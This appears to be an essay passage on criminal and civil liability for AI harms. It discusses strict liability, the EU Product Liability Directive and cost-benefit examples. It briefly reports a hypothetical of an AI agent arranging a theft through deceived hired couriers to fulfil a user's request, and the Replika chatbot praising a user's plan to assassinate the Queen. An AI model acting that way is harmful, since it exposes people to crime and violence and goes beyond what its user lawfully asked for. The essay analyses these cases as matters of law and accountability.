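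*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a wider version of this gap, in which AI agents hire people online to do physical jobs. For example, a user might ask an agent to obtain a rare watch cheaply, and the agent might arrange a theft and pay a courier to deliver the watch. The user asked for something legal, and the courier thought it was an ordinary delivery. If the person who carried out the theft was also deceived, perhaps about who owned the watch, then nobody involved had a guilty mind. If the user is anonymous, prosecutors also cannot establish what the user intended.

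A chatbot has already encouraged a crime. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a court would probably have convicted a human who gave this encouragement. The judge who sentenced Chail did not focus on whether Replika was liable.

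The paper proposes that users be criminally liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Deliberately bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence. The paper also proposes strict liability for developers for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

The second offence is easy to defend, because it punishes a deliberate act. Strict criminal liability is harder to justify than strict civil liability, because a conviction treats someone as a wrongdoer even for harm they could not have prevented, while making a company pay for such harm spreads the cost of an accident. Matthias's objection is much more convincing here than against the EU's product rules. A law against *recklessness*, meaning knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, would apply to a developer who ran a dangerous test despite clear warnings, but not to one who was surprised by the result.

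### Would strict liability keep useful systems off the market?

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages companies from releasing things that do more good than harm. Suppose a program for diagnosing disease would be worth £10 million to patients, earn its developer £3 million and cause £4 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society would be £6 million better off with the program. If liability depends on fault, the careful developer owes nothing and releases it. Under strict liability the developer would lose £1 million, so it might not release the program. The judge in Georgia had a similar concern about language models.

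One reply is that the developer can raise the program's price. Patients who gain £10 million from the program should be willing to pay at least £1 million more for it, and the price would then reflect its full cost. This works less well if the developer gives the product away, or if the product mostly benefits people who don't pay for it.

Supporters of strict liability can also change the numbers. If the program were worth only £3.5 million to patients but earned £3 million and caused £4 million of harm, society would be worse off with it. Under a fault-based rule, a careful developer would release it anyway because somebody else would bear the harm. Strict liability would prevent the release. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology, something Walters could not show.

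The EU's rules are milder than the strict liability in these examples, because a manufacturer pays only if its product is defective. A diagnostic program that misses a few tumours might still be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and then its developer would owe the patients nothing. The Directive makes other concessions to innovation. It exempts non-commercial open-source software and keeps the development-risk defence, except where a country removes it. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover a victim's compensation from a small company whose software it uses.

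The European Union predicts that the Directive will encourage people to adopt AI, because victims will have the same protection whatever technology harms them and businesses will know which rules apply to them. This is plausible, but the EU is assessing its own law. Four decades of strict liability have not stopped companies from selling cars and kettles in Europe. That is encouraging but not decisive, because one fault in a widely used model can affect millions of people at once, which makes the cost harder to predict and insure. The Commission must report on the Directive's costs and benefits, and on whether companies can get insurance, by 9 December 2030.
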